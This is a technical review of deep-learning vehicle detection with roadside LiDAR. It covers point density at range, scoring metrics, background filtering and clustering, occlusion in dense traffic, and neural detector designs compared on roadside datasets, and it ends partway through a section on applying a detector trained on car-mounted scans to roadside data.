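# Roadside LiDAR vehicle detection with deep learning: how reliable it is and where it fails

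## What a roadside LiDAR measures and how vehicle detection is scored

A roadside LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor is a laser scanner on a pole, signal mast or gantry beside a road. It measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing reflected laser pulses, typically completing ten full scans a second. Software then picks out the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. This software is now often a neural network, a program that learns the task from scans in which people have marked these road users. *Beam-Wise Statistical Background Subtraction for Static Roadside LiDAR* (2026) lists traffic monitoring, adaptive traffic control and urban planning among the uses. *Roadside lidar-based scene understanding toward intelligent traffic perception* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds trajectory prediction and collision risk assessment.

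A traffic count can still be accurate if a vehicle briefly drops out of the data, but a collision warning may fail. How much anyone can rely on a detection depends first on how many laser pulses return from the vehicle, and then on what counted as a correct detection when the detector was tested.

### From pulse to point cloud

The sensor sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the distance is d = c·t/2. The echo from a car 40 m away arrives after about 267 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm.

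Each pulse also has a known direction. The rotation of the sensor head gives the horizontal angle θ, and the tilt of the laser that fired gives the vertical angle φ. With the sensor at the origin, the distance and the two angles fix a point:

x = d·cos φ·cos θ, y = d·cos φ·sin θ, z = d·sin φ

A return is one reflected pulse, stored as a point with a position and a brightness. All the returns from one scan form a point cloud. A pulse normally stops at the first solid surface it meets, so the cloud shows only the sides of objects that face the sensor. A car behind a bus leaves few or no points, an effect called occlusion.

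A spinning LiDAR stacks its lasers vertically, and its beam count is the number of laser lines. *Object Detection Based on Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Driving Automation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists commercial models with 16, 32, 40, 64, 80 and 128 beams. If the head fires every 0.2°, each beam sends 1,800 pulses per revolution, so a 128-beam sensor sends about 230,000. Most of these pulses hit the road, buildings, trees or nothing.

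### A sensor that stays in one place

According to Sun and colleagues, most roadside projects take a LiDAR designed for cars and mount it on a pole. Roadside sensors generally sit more than 5 m up to cover a larger area, so the traffic is all below the horizon and beams that point upward miss it. The 32L-LiDAR-R, made for roadside use by the Chinese company Wanji Technology, spreads its 32 beams between the horizontal and 37° below it. By contrast, *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the beam angles of a general-purpose 16-beam sensor and found only eight beams below the horizon.

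The background stays constant too, because a fixed LiDAR scans the same kerbs and walls for years, while the surroundings of one on a car keep changing. Software can therefore learn the empty scene and subtract it. But the constant background is a drawback in training, because scans from one site give a network only one background to learn from. Sun and colleagues listed this lack of variety and a shortage of large roadside datasets among the limits on deep learning at the roadside. The sensor also has to work in rain, snow and fog, which weaken the returns from vehicles, reduce their number and add false points.

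Some research sensors are mounted lower. Cui and colleagues placed theirs at 1.5 m for the main tests and 2.5 m for some others, and a wrong-way driving study described below used a height of about 1 m. At those heights, one car hides another more easily than it would from a 5 m pole, so the results do not transfer directly to higher mounts.

### How many pulses land on a car

LiDAR beams spread apart with distance. Two adjacent beams separated by an angle a strike an upright surface at range r about r·tan(a) apart, or somewhat farther apart if they slope steeply down. The sensors that Cui and colleagues compared have vertical beam spacings of about 2° for the 16-beam model, 1° for the 32-beam model and 0.1° in the densest part of the 80- and 128-beam models.

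At 40 m, a LiDAR with a horizontal step of 0.2° measures points about 0.14 m apart. If the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall directly faces the sensor at that range, each beam that crosses it produces about 13 points.

| Angle between beams | Gap at 40 m | Beams across the car | Points on its rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.40 m | about 1 | about 13 |
| 1° | 0.70 m | about 2 | about 26 |
| 0.1° | 0.07 m | about 21 | about 270 |

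These are estimates for a solid rectangle. With a real car, some pulses pass through the windows, and a raised sensor also gets some points from the roof. Doubling the range halves both the number of beams that hit the car and the number of points per beam, leaving about a quarter of the points. With 2° spacing, beyond about 43 m the gap between beams is larger than the car's height, so a sensor mounted near car height can complete a turn without any beam hitting the car.

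The formula agrees well with a real beam layout. From the measured beam angles of the 80-beam sensor, Cui and colleagues calculated that 43, 21 and 10 beams fall on a car at 20, 40 and 80 m, a quantity they call the effective beam count. Their annotators needed about 40 points on a target to determine its position, extent and heading from a single scan. The cars in the first two rows of the table have fewer points than that.

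### From one scan to a message

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadside LiDAR and HD-Map Framework for Early Wrong-Way Driving Detection*, used a 40-beam LiDAR to monitor a roundabout in Gwangju, South Korea, and a small on-site computer to process ten scans a second.

The software first discards points outside the roadway. Other systems also remove the learned background at this stage, which can delete a real vehicle before any detector runs. Sun and colleagues reported that the filters they reviewed, which build the background from many scans, failed on vehicles that stand still for a while. Wind can also move the sensor so that its scans no longer line up with the stored background.

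A neural network called CenterPoint then detects vehicles in the remaining points. It outputs 3D bounding boxes, each with a position, size, heading and class, such as car or truck. Detectors of this type also give each box a confidence score, and the operator has to choose a cut-off. A car with few returns may get no box, or one that scores below the cut-off.

Tracking then links boxes from successive scans into the path of one vehicle. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each vehicle should be in the next scan and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A track ends if detections stop for too long, and the tracker can swap the identities of two vehicles that pass close together. A traffic count may then include one car twice or miss it at the counting line.

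In the Gwangju system, further rules turn tracks into warnings. The software matches each vehicle to a lane on a detailed digital map and compares its heading with the direction of that lane. It flags the vehicle if its heading and predicted path both run against the lane, with a heading threshold of 135°, and it is moving faster than 1 m/s. Confirmation takes three consecutive scans, or about 0.2 s from the first to the third. These rules are meant to suppress false alarms, but they can also make the system miss a real vehicle, because the software does not check vehicles that it cannot match to a lane. One missed scan can also delay a confirmation.

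The last step is to send a message to a signal controller or, by radio, to nearby vehicles (V2X, for vehicle-to-everything). Some vehicles also broadcast their own positions, so a car may appear in two messages. Zhang, Zhou and Liu, in *Roadside LiDAR for C-ITS*, merged the two streams to remove duplicates. A wrong merge could presumably erase a vehicle that every earlier step had handled correctly. *Vehicle Detection and Tracking with Roadside LiDAR Using Improved ResNet18* states that helping automated vehicles requires a delay of less than 100 milliseconds, even for the slowest scans. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time.

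### What counts as finding a vehicle

To score a detector, people draw boxes around the vehicles by hand, and a program matches the detector's boxes to the hand-drawn ones. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that are real vehicles. If a set of scans contains 100 vehicles and a detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of which match a vehicle, its recall is 81% and its precision is 90%. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision.

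Both numbers depend on the matching rule. The most common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. KITTI, a benchmark of scans and photographs taken from a car, made particular thresholds standard. Its page *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. *Object Detection Evaluation* specifies that KITTI's 3D contest uses the overlap between 3D boxes.

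A detection can fail the 70% overlap threshold because of fairly small errors in its box. If a predicted box is the same size as a true box 4.5 m long but is shifted 1 m lengthwise, the two share 3.5 m of length and cover 5.5 m together, so the IoU is 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64. The car counts as missed, and the detection counts as false because its box matched nothing. A box can be shifted about 0.8 m lengthwise and still pass, but only 0.3 m sideways for a car 1.8 m wide. Errors in size combine across dimensions, so a perfectly centred box that is 12% too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.68 and fails.

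Roadside scans are prone to this kind of error because when the returns come only from the rear of a car, the network has to estimate where the front is. *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) describes the 70% threshold as quite challenging for objects that have few points or are partly visible. The 1 m error is harmless for a lane count, so a failed match overstates the problem there, but the error could matter a good deal when estimating the gap between two cars.

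Average precision (AP) removes the need to pick one confidence cut-off. The scorer lowers the cut-off step by step, notes the precision at a set R of recall levels, and takes the mean:

AP = (1/|R|) · Σ p(r), summed over the levels r in R

Here p(r) is the highest precision the detector reaches at recall r or above. mAP is the mean of AP over several classes, such as cars and cyclists. KITTI originally used eleven recall levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Because these included zero, a detector whose single most confident box was right scored 1/11, about 9%, even if it found nothing else. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) proposed 40 levels without the zero, and KITTI adopted them in October 2019. AP figures from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

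Other benchmarks match boxes by distance. *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset from cars in Boston and Singapore, accepts a detection if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre on the ground plane, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The box with the 1 m shift would count as found at the 2 m and 4 m limits. This rule is fairer to small objects, because a slight offset can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap. But a box with the wrong length or heading can also pass, so *nuScenes* reports those errors separately. It also reports the centre error, which is the average distance between predicted and true centres among the matched boxes.

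Detectors with the same headline score can differ widely in their separate errors. In the 2019 *nuScenes* results, a LiDAR detector called PointPillars and a camera detector called MonoDIS had almost equal mAP, at 30.5% and 30.4%. PointPillars had a centre error of 0.52 m and a speed error of 0.32 m/s, compared with 0.74 m and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. The two are therefore not equally suited to measuring how fast two cars are closing on each other.

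Cui and colleagues used a 2 m limit in their roadside tests, and one of their results shows how much the score depends on that choice. With the 32-beam sensor, CenterPoint found 67% of the cars between 40 and 60 m away. The matched boxes had an average centre error of 0.98 m and an average IoU of only 0.41, which means at least two in five of those cars would fail KITTI's 70% test.

Cui and colleagues removed every scan in which the target had fewer than 40 points before they scored the detectors. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they could not label such targets reliably, but it means that a car with 13 or 26 points, as in the table above, never counts as a miss. The 67% covers only cars with enough points to label, while a working roadside system has to deal with the others as well.

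### How long a vehicle stays unseen

All of these scores treat each scan separately and then pool the results. Suppose a car is in view for ten seconds at ten scans a second, and the detector finds it in 90 of the 100 scans, for a recall of 90%. If the ten misses are scattered singly, a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 m between the detections on either side of a miss. If they are consecutive, it travels about 15 m undetected, perhaps straight through a crossing. Recall is the same in both cases, and so is AP if the confidence scores are the same. Consecutive misses therefore need a separate measure, especially where the output triggers a warning.

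*nuScenes* introduced two tracking metrics. Track initialization duration is the time from a vehicle's first appearance until its first detection, and longest gap duration is the longest time it goes undetected. *nuScenes* argues that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. In a tracking comparison of three detectors, MonoDIS had the most interruptions but the lowest longest gap duration, even though the strongest LiDAR detector was far more accurate overall. Ranking the detectors by mAP would not have shown that MonoDIS had the shortest gaps by this measure.

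*Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports a related metric, the average number of seconds a track stays correctly matched to its object. It is easy to interpret, but false detections do not lower it, and neither do poorly placed boxes that still pass the matching threshold.

The clearest evidence on gaps in detection comes from pedestrians. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same detections from a robot moving among people. The trackers had similar scores, between 24% and 30%, on HOTA, which combines accuracy in detecting objects and in keeping their identities. When detections stopped for one second, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45% of cases, another did in 37%, and the other five did in less than 1%.

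Part of this is a design choice, since many trackers stop publishing a position soon after detections end. One of them, Fast-Poly, reported a valid position throughout only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but it gave the person the same identity afterwards in 79% of them. That would be adequate for a traffic count, but a warning system would have had no position to act on for half a second. These percentages should not be applied to roadside vehicles, because cars in lanes are probably easier to extrapolate than people in a crowd and cover far more ground in a second.

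A study can also score the events a system is meant to catch. Kim and colleagues did this for wrong-way driving, counting a warning as correct if it overlapped in time with a true event by more than 0.3 s or with a temporal IoU above 0.1. Their system caught all 36 events in staged drives and raised no false alarms in 155 normal passes. But they marked the true events on a display of the system's own detections and tracks, without a camera or any other independent record, so a car that the detector never found might not have been listed as an event. As they acknowledge, the test checked the wrong-way rules but did not independently measure missed detections or lost tracks.

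## Background subtraction and clustering before neural detectors

Early roadside systems had no neural detector. They modeled the empty scene, removed it from each new scan, grouped the remaining points into objects, classified the objects and tracked them over time. Most roadside methods still worked this way in 2022, according to Sun and colleagues.

In 2019, Zhao, Xu and colleagues described a complete system of this kind in *Detection and tracking of pedestrians and vehicles using roadside LiDAR sensors*. They mounted 16-beam sensors about 1.8 m above the ground at three intersections in Reno, Nevada.

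### Learning the empty scene

The Reno system removed the background with a density filter, which the same research group had developed earlier:

1. Overlay 3,000 scans, or five minutes of data at ten scans a second.
2. Divide the space into cubes with 5 cm edges and count the points in each cube.
3. Mark a cube as background if its count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 19 points within 5 m of the sensor, 10 points from 5 to 10 m, and 7 points beyond that.
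4. In each new scan, delete every point that falls in a background cube.

The filter removed about 99.2% of the background points. Smaller cubes make it more accurate but need more memory and computing time.

In *Proof-of-Concept Research of Roadside LiDAR Sensing Multimodal Traffic*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) replaced the cubes with a table in which each cell stores the distance to the background for one beam at one horizontal angle. The software sorts the distances measured in a cell into groups and takes the farthest group as background if it contains a large share of the scans. In one cell, 2,587 of 3,000 scans returned a point from the edge of a building, and vehicles blocked the building in others. The software set the threshold at 19.18 m, the shortest distance in the building's group, and treated anything nearer as a possible road user. Bushes that sway in the wind need a second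 pass, in which a small trained classifier recognises them and the software adjusts the thresholds.

Zhang and Jin (2022), in *Roadside LiDAR Vehicle Detection and Tracking Using Range and Intensity Background Subtraction*, used the brightness of the returns as well as their distance. Their distance filter treats each cell separately:

1. Build a histogram of the distances measured over many scans (4,000 in their example).
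2. If most pulses never return, set the background to a maximum distance, such as 200 m.
3. Otherwise, find the tallest bar, discard distances more than two standard deviations beyond it, and redraw the histogram with finer bars.
4. Draw a straight line from the top of the tallest bar to the foot of the histogram at zero distance. The bar farthest from this line marks the threshold.

The brightness filter treats each beam separately. It puts the beam's 1,800 brightness readings from scan t into a column i(t), and finds the matrix A that best predicts each scan from the one before, so that i(t+1) ≈ A·i(t). The method, called dynamic mode decomposition, then rewrites the readings as a sum of patterns:

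i(t) ≈ Σ bⱼ·φⱼ·λⱼ^(t−1)

Here φⱼ is a pattern of brightness around the circle that the beam sweeps, and bⱼ is its strength. The eigenvalue λⱼ of A is the factor by which the pattern changes from one scan to the next. A pattern with λⱼ = 1 never changes, so the filter classifies it as background. The other patterns represent moving objects.

Zhang and Jin compared the result with scans they cleaned by hand. At least 97% of the points their method kept belonged to road users, but it kept only 73% of the road users' points within 30 m and 70% between 30 and 100 m. At that rate, a car with 13 points would have about nine left. Xu and colleagues' table method lost a smaller share of points in a small test with one vehicle at each distance. It kept 62 of the 69 points on a car 45.7 m away and 13 of the 15 on one 75.5 m away.

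### From leftover points to tracked vehicles

The next step is clustering, which groups nearby points into objects. The Reno system adapted DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that counts each point's neighbours within a search radius. A point with enough neighbours starts or extends a cluster, and isolated points count as noise. DBSCAN does not require the number of road users in advance.

A single search radius works poorly with LiDAR because the gaps between points grow with distance and are much larger vertically than horizontally. For a 16-beam sensor at 30 m, the vertical gap H is about 1.05 m and the horizontal gap L about 0.10 m. A sphere large enough to connect two beams would also merge pedestrians standing less than 1 m apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched within an ellipsoid, with a half-height R₁ and a half-width R₂ based on these gaps. The ellipsoid can contain at most about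 (2R₁/H + 1)·(2R₂/L + 1) points, and they found that requiring about 40% of this maximum gave the best clusters. The resulting thresholds were 40, 25 and 10 points in three zones extending to 10, 25 and 40 m, respectively. The zones overlapped by 2 m so that the software could rejoin a vehicle straddling a border.

The system distinguished vehicles from pedestrians using the number of points in each cluster, the cluster's distance from the sensor and the main direction in which its points spread. Pedestrians' points spread mostly upward, and vehicles' points mostly along the ground. A neural network with seven units in its hidden layer used these three features to classify correctly about 96% of clusters within 30 m of the sensor.

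The system tracked each vehicle by the corner nearest the sensor, which is usually the best-measured part. A Kalman filter predicted the corner's position, and the software matched that prediction to the closest cluster in the search area. This is fairly safe at low speeds, since a car at 20 mph moves only 0.9 m between scans, far less than the usual distance to the next car. The tracker dropped a vehicle after about 1.5 s without a match, so longer occlusions need other methods.

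### What a fixed viewpoint saves

A sensor that never moves can measure its background directly, so the detector doesn't have to learn what buildings and trees look like from thousands of labelled examples. This was attractive when few labelled roadside scans existed and networks trained on scans from car-mounted sensors worked poorly on roadside data, as Zhang and Jin found when they tried one. The approach still needs some labels. The Reno researchers trained their small classifier on 4,800 labelled clusters from one intersection.

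Computing time varies widely. The table method took less than 1 millisecond per scan on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the older density filter. Zhang and Jin's method took 260 milliseconds, which is too slow for a sensor that completes a scan every 100 milliseconds.

An engineer can also check why the software deleted a point. If the point was at 19.5 m, the table shows that the background in that cell starts at 19.18 m. Finding out why a large neural network missed a car is much harder.

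### Stopped, split and merged vehicles

All of these filters treat whatever stays the same as background, which can include a car waiting at a red light. If the car waits for 30 s while the density filter is learning, it appears in 300 scans and can easily put more than seven points into a 5 cm cube. The filter then deletes points from later cars that pass through that cube. The brightness filter has a similar problem, because a stationary car produces a pattern with λ close to 1. Zhang and Jin list the "sleeping foreground object" among the known difficulties of background modelling in video. Learning over several signal cycles helps, but a filter that keeps updating its background may still treat a broken-down vehicle as background.

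Clustering can also split one vehicle in two. A pole 0.3 m wide and 10 m from the sensor casts a shadow about 0.9 m wide on a car at 30 m. If the horizontal search radius is smaller than this gap, the front and rear of the car may be counted as separate vehicles. A larger radius would join the two parts, but it could also merge two cars queuing bumper to bumper.

The Reno results suggest that extra clusters were more common than missed road users. Across 100 scans at each of the three sites, the software detected a total of 914 clusters, while the video showed 877 road users. Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of about 96%, but they compared only totals, so a missed car and a false cluster could cancel out.

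Partial occlusion can also distort speed estimates. If a nearer vehicle hides the corner that the tracker is following, the box shrinks and its corner jumps. A jump of 1 m between two scans adds 10 m/s to the estimated speed. The Reno system checked the ratio of each box's length to its width and ignored the corner when the ratio changed abruptly.

### Settings that suit only one site

Zhang and Jin criticised earlier filters for settings that relied mainly on engineers' experience and transferred poorly. Researchers had also tested these filters mostly on their own recordings, which made the results hard to compare. In *A Fully Interpretable Statistical Approach for Roadside LiDAR Background Subtraction*, Iglesias, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2025) tested a new filter on RCooper, a public dataset with scans from an intersection and a road corridor.

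The background filter divides the ground into 20 cm squares and stores the typical height and spread of the background points in each. It keeps a point if its square was empty in the background scans, or if the square now holds noticeably more points than it did in those scans and the point's height is unusual for that square. It then removes isolated points.

With the same settings and ten background scans, 80% of the points that the filter kept from single rotating sensors at the intersection belonged to road users, compared with 31% in the corridor. With 100 background scans, the corridor figure fell further, to 13%.

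The filter removed at least half the points from a similar share of road users in both places, 20% in the corridor and 23% at the intersection. The main difference was therefore how much background remained, which a clustering step could group into false vehicles. The filter also took 575 milliseconds to process each scan from a rotating sensor when run on a cheap Jetson Nano computer.

Sun and colleagues pointed out that errors like these affect the later steps. Clustering cannot recover points that the filter has deleted, and the classifier processes only the clusters it receives.

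### Counting vehicles in dense traffic

Even a perfect background filter cannot detect a vehicle that no laser pulse reaches. In *Traffic Volume Detection Using Infrastructure-Based LiDAR under Different Levels of Service Conditions* (2021), Zhao, Xu and colleagues estimated how often this happens. Highway engineers grade traffic by level of service, from A for free flow to F for breakdown.

The study simulated a freeway with two lanes in each direction and sensors 2.4 m high in the median. It counted vehicles within 100 m of the first sensor in either direction along the road. Its 30 scenarios combined grades A to E with truck shares from 5% to 30%. Cars and trucks were plain boxes. For each vehicle in each scan, the software counted the pulses that would hit it on an otherwise empty road (M) and the number of these that nearer vehicles blocked (N). A vehicle was fully detectable if N =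 0, partially detectable if N was between 0 and M, and undetectable if N = M.

Xu and colleagues give the full results. Counting each vehicle once per scan, the first three columns of figures below show the share of cases in which the vehicle was undetectable. The last column shows the share of vehicles that stayed undetectable for at least a second.

| Sensors | Grade A, 5% trucks | Grade E, 5% trucks | Grade E, 30% trucks | Hidden for 1 s or more (grade E, 30% trucks) |
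|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-beam | 2.1% | 5.8% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Two 16-beam | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| One 32-beam | 1.5% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 22.5% |
| Two 32-beam | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

Adding a second sensor helped far more than doubling the number of beams, since extra beams from the same spot cannot reach vehicles hidden behind a truck. The study reports an accuracy of 95% for two 32-beam sensors in the worst scenario, which is 100% minus the 4.8% in the table. The simulation did not include a detector, so this figure is based on the assumption that software finds every vehicle hit by at least one unblocked pulse. Xu and colleagues write elsewhere that correct identification needs at least two beams on the object. However, a vehicle hidden in some scans may still be counted when it reappears. The 95% is therefore an estimate of visibility, and the error in an actual traffic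 count could be larger or smaller.

The researchers compared the simulation with an hour of morning traffic at each of two sites near Reno. The observed shares of partially detectable vehicles differed from the simulated shares by an average of 0.92 percentage points at one site and 0.62 at the other. The researchers could not check the undetectable vehicles because they had no independent count. Neither site combined heavy congestion with many trucks, so the worst scenario remained untested.

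Zhang and Jin compared LiDAR vehicle counts at a New Jersey intersection with a benchmark from a commercial video system. Their 128-beam sensor stood beside the intersection on a tripod 1.7 m high. The LiDAR counted 1,008 vehicles and the video system 1,064, which they report as 94.7% accuracy. But the LiDAR counted 14% too many eastbound vehicles and about 13% too few westbound and northbound ones, and these errors partly cancelled in the total. The absolute errors by direction add up to 93 vehicles, or 8.7% of the video count. The benchmark was also imperfect, with a stated accuracy of more than 95%. Zhang and Jin attributed most of the errors to nearby vehicles that blocked the sensor's view of the farther lanes.

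### The filter in front of a neural network

Researchers still develop background filters. *Background Filtering and Target Detection for Traffic Objects with Roadside LiDAR* (2025) combines point density with the distance to neighbouring points. But in newer systems, a neural network often does the clustering and classification, and the filter only prepares its input.

*Practical Assessment of Low-Cost LiDAR Sensors for Roadside Units in Autonomous Driving* (Jang, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested two neural detectors, SECOND and Part-A2-Free, with and without a background filter. The scans came from three relatively cheap sensors hung from a pedestrian overpass in Seoul. The filter marks small cubes that contain points in a large share of the scans used to learn the background, then deletes new points close to those cubes. It added only 1 to 5 milliseconds to the processing of each scan.

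With a 16-beam sensor, background filtering raised SECOND's recall for vehicles from 32% to 96% and its precision from 34% to 95%. The gain depended heavily on the sensor and the detector. With the Livox MID-360, SECOND's recall rose only from 23% to 31%, and Part-A2-Free gained at most about 7 percentage points in recall with any of the sensors. Both detectors missed more than half of the vehicles in the unfiltered scans. A detector that already works well on unfiltered roadside scans would gain much less from filtering, and it would still miss any stopped vehicle that the filter had removed as background.

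## Neural detectors move from cars to the roadside

Most neural detectors used at the roadside come from research on self-driving cars. Researchers developed them on scans like those in KITTI, recorded by a sensor on a car's roof. These detectors usually sort the points into a regular grid, because convolution, the standard operation for images, needs one. A convolution slides a small set of learned weights across the grid and computes new values, called features, for each cell from the cell and its neighbours.

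The designs differ in the shape of the cells, how information passes between them, and how the network proposes boxes. All three choices affect how well the network detects a car with only 13 or 26 returns.

### Voxels and sparse convolution

Yan, Mao and Li (2018), in *SECOND*, divided the space in front of the car into voxels, small blocks 0.2 m long, 0.2 m wide and 0.4 m high. For cars, the detector works as follows:

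1. Crop the scan to 70.4 m ahead, 40 m to either side, and heights from 3 m below the sensor to 1 m above it.
2. Assign each point to its voxel, up to 35 points per voxel.
3. Pass the points in each voxel through a small learned layer and keep the largest value of each feature.
4. Combine neighbouring voxels with 3D convolutions, reducing the number of height layers until the volume becomes a flat map of the scene from above.
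5. Run a 2D network over the map to predict the boxes.

The cropped space holds about 1.4 million voxels, but only 5,000 to 8,000 of them contain points in a KITTI scan. SECOND saves time with sparse convolution, which skips any output whose filter window contains no occupied voxels. Some of its layers compute an output only where the voxel itself is occupied, because otherwise the occupied region would grow with every layer and slow the network down. SECOND processed 20 scans a second.

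The boxes start out as anchors, which are templates of a fixed size. The car anchor is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high, and its centre is 1 m below the sensor. The network places it at every position on the map in two orientations, 0° and 90°, and predicts a confidence score and a set of corrections for each copy. For example:

Δx = (x − xₐ)/dₐ, Δz = (z − zₐ)/hₐ, Δl = log(l/lₐ)

Here x, z and l are the true box's position along the road, height and length. The subscript a marks the anchor's values, hₐ is its height, and dₐ is the diagonal of its base, about 4.2 m. During training, an anchor counts as a car if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.6 and as background if it is below 0.45. Training ignores anchors in between.

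Sparse returns make it harder for the network to combine information from different voxels. On a car at 40 m with 26 points, the points lie in two rows 0.7 m apart in height. If voxels are 0.4 m high, an empty voxel usually separates the rows. When this happens, a filter three voxels wide cannot combine the two rows in the stricter layers, so they stay separate until a later step merges voxels from different heights.

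### Pillars

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) removed the vertical divisions, leaving a grid of columns, or pillars, 0.16 m square. The network describes each point by nine numbers: its three coordinates, its brightness, its offset from the mean of the pillar's points in three directions, and its offset from the pillar's centre in the two horizontal directions. A learned layer turns these into 64 features, and the network keeps the largest value of each feature within the pillar. The result is laid out like an image with 64 channels, so the remaining layers need only fast 2D convolutions. PointPillars uses anchors, as SECOND does, and processed 62 scans a second.

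Compressing a pillar into one set of features loses some vertical structure. This matters most for a car near the sensor, where a single pillar may contain points from the bonnet, windscreen and roof. A distant car has less vertical detail to lose. If 13 points lie in one row across the rear of a car, most pillars there contain one point or none. A lone point is its own mean, so the three of its nine numbers that measure offset from the mean are zero, and the pillar contributes little more than one position and one brightness value.

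### Predicting centres instead of adjusting anchors

CenterPoint, the detector in the Gwangju wrong-way system, replaces anchors with a heat map of the scene from above, with a peak wherever it predicts the centre of a vehicle. At each peak it also predicts the size, height and heading of the box. This suits an intersection, where vehicles turn through every angle, better than anchor templates in two fixed orientations.

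LiDAR measures surfaces, but the centre of a car is inside it. If only the rear of a 4.5 m car returns pulses, the centre is 2.25 m beyond the nearest points, or about 11 cells away on a grid with 0.2 m cells. The network has to spread information from those points across the empty cells to the centre. With few points, the peak that marks the centre may be too low to pass the confidence cut-off or may be in the wrong place.

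### Transformers and Mamba

An ordinary convolution combines only nearby cells, so a network needs many layers to combine information from across a large intersection. Transformers can connect distant cells directly. For each cell, they compute a weighted average of the features of other cells, and the weights depend on how well the features match. Comparing every cell with every other takes n² weights for n cells, or 64 million for 8,000 occupied pillars. SST, a transformer for LiDAR, therefore compares cells only within local regions. In tests for *PillarMamba* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), it still took 133 milliseconds per scan on a powerful RTX 4090 graphics card, which is too slow for ten scans a second. Transformers also can't add missing data, and a distant car occupies only a few cells.

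Mamba, a newer type of network, reads the cells as a sequence and keeps a running memory h:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, yₜ = C·hₜ

Here xₜ holds the features of cell t, and yₜ is the output for that cell. A controls how much of the memory is kept at each step, B controls how much of the new cell is added to it, and C controls how the network computes the output from it. The network adjusts these values to the input. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells, not to its square.

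The weakness of this approach is that turning a map into a sequence separates neighbouring cells. A map 102.4 m wide with 0.2 m cells has 512 cells in a row, so if Mamba reads it row by row, a cell and the one directly below it are 512 steps apart. If the memory kept 99% of its content at each step, only 0.6% would remain after 512 steps. Most of the cells in between are empty, so the traces of a car with few points can fade before the scan reaches the car's next row. Reading the map in four directions, as Mamba networks for images do, helps only partly. PillarMamba adds ordinary local convolutions to reconnect neighbouring cells.

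Zhang and colleagues compared these families on DAIR-V2X-I, a Chinese roadside dataset. The table gives the AP for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The difficulty levels depend on a vehicle's size, how much of it is hidden and whether the edge of the view cuts it off.

| Detector | Design | Easy | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars, anchors | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| SECOND | Voxels, anchors | 71.5% | 54.0% |
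| SST | Pillars, transformer | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| CenterPoint | Pillars, centres | 85.1% | 70.4% |
| PillarMamba | Pillars, Mamba, centres | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and single points | 86.2% | 71.4% |

CenterPoint scores 16 percentage points higher than PointPillars at the moderate level, though the two differ in more than their anchors. Newer designs improve vehicle detection very little. A version of CenterPoint that keeps the map at full resolution scored 85.7% at the easy level, within 0.1 points of PillarMamba, and took 79 milliseconds per scan compared with PillarMamba's 70. PillarMamba's additions to plain Mamba raised the moderate score by 0.4 points for vehicles and 2.1 for pedestrians.

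### A design for uneven density

Zhang and colleagues built PillarMamba on the premise that roadside scans cover the ground more densely than scans from a car. *PillarID* (2026), by much the same group, repeats this premise. The paper on VPMambaNet, another 2026 network, instead stresses that a roadside scan is dense near the pole and very sparse far away. The two views are compatible, since a raised sensor can cover more of the road surface and still get few returns from each distant car.

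VPMambaNet divides every scan into two grids, using voxels to preserve the vertical detail of nearby vehicles and pillars to cover sparse areas efficiently. It processes each grid's feature map along a Hilbert curve, a winding path through adjacent cells that mostly keeps neighbouring cells close together, and then along rows and columns to connect distant areas. It then uses transformer-style attention to combine each pillar's features with those of the voxels around it, and a CenterPoint-style output predicts the boxes.

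On DAIR-V2X-I, VPMambaNet scored 87.3% at the easy level and 73.6% at the moderate level. Its advantage was mostly beyond 50 m, where it scored 50.7%, compared with 46.2% for Voxel R-CNN and 45.5% for CenterPoint. Between 30 and 50 m, it beat Voxel R-CNN by only 0.4 points. Joining the two grids without the new scanning and fusion steps gave a lower score than using either grid alone. The full network took 81 milliseconds per scan on an RTX 4090. With a sensor that completes ten scans a second, that leaves only 19 milliseconds per scan for tracking and messages, and a roadside computer may well be slower.

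Even a detector designed for the purpose reaches an AP of only about 50% beyond 50 m, at a fairly lenient threshold. The test labels of DAIR-V2X-I are unpublished, so researchers report scores on the validation set, which they can consult while choosing a design. The PillarMamba paper gives the size of the validation set as 20% of the scans, while the VPMambaNet paper gives 30%. Differences of a point or less between detectors should therefore carry little weight.

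### A car-trained detector finds nothing

All the detectors in that table were trained on roadside scans. In 2022, Zhang and Jin instead took a detector trained on scans from a car-mounted sensor and applied it directly to roadside scans. They trained PointPillars on 2,560 scans from PandaSet, a dataset recorded with a 64-beam sensor on a car. On PandaSet, the network found 53% of the cars, and 90% of its car detections were correct. They then ran it on scans from their 128-beam sensor at the New Jersey intersection.

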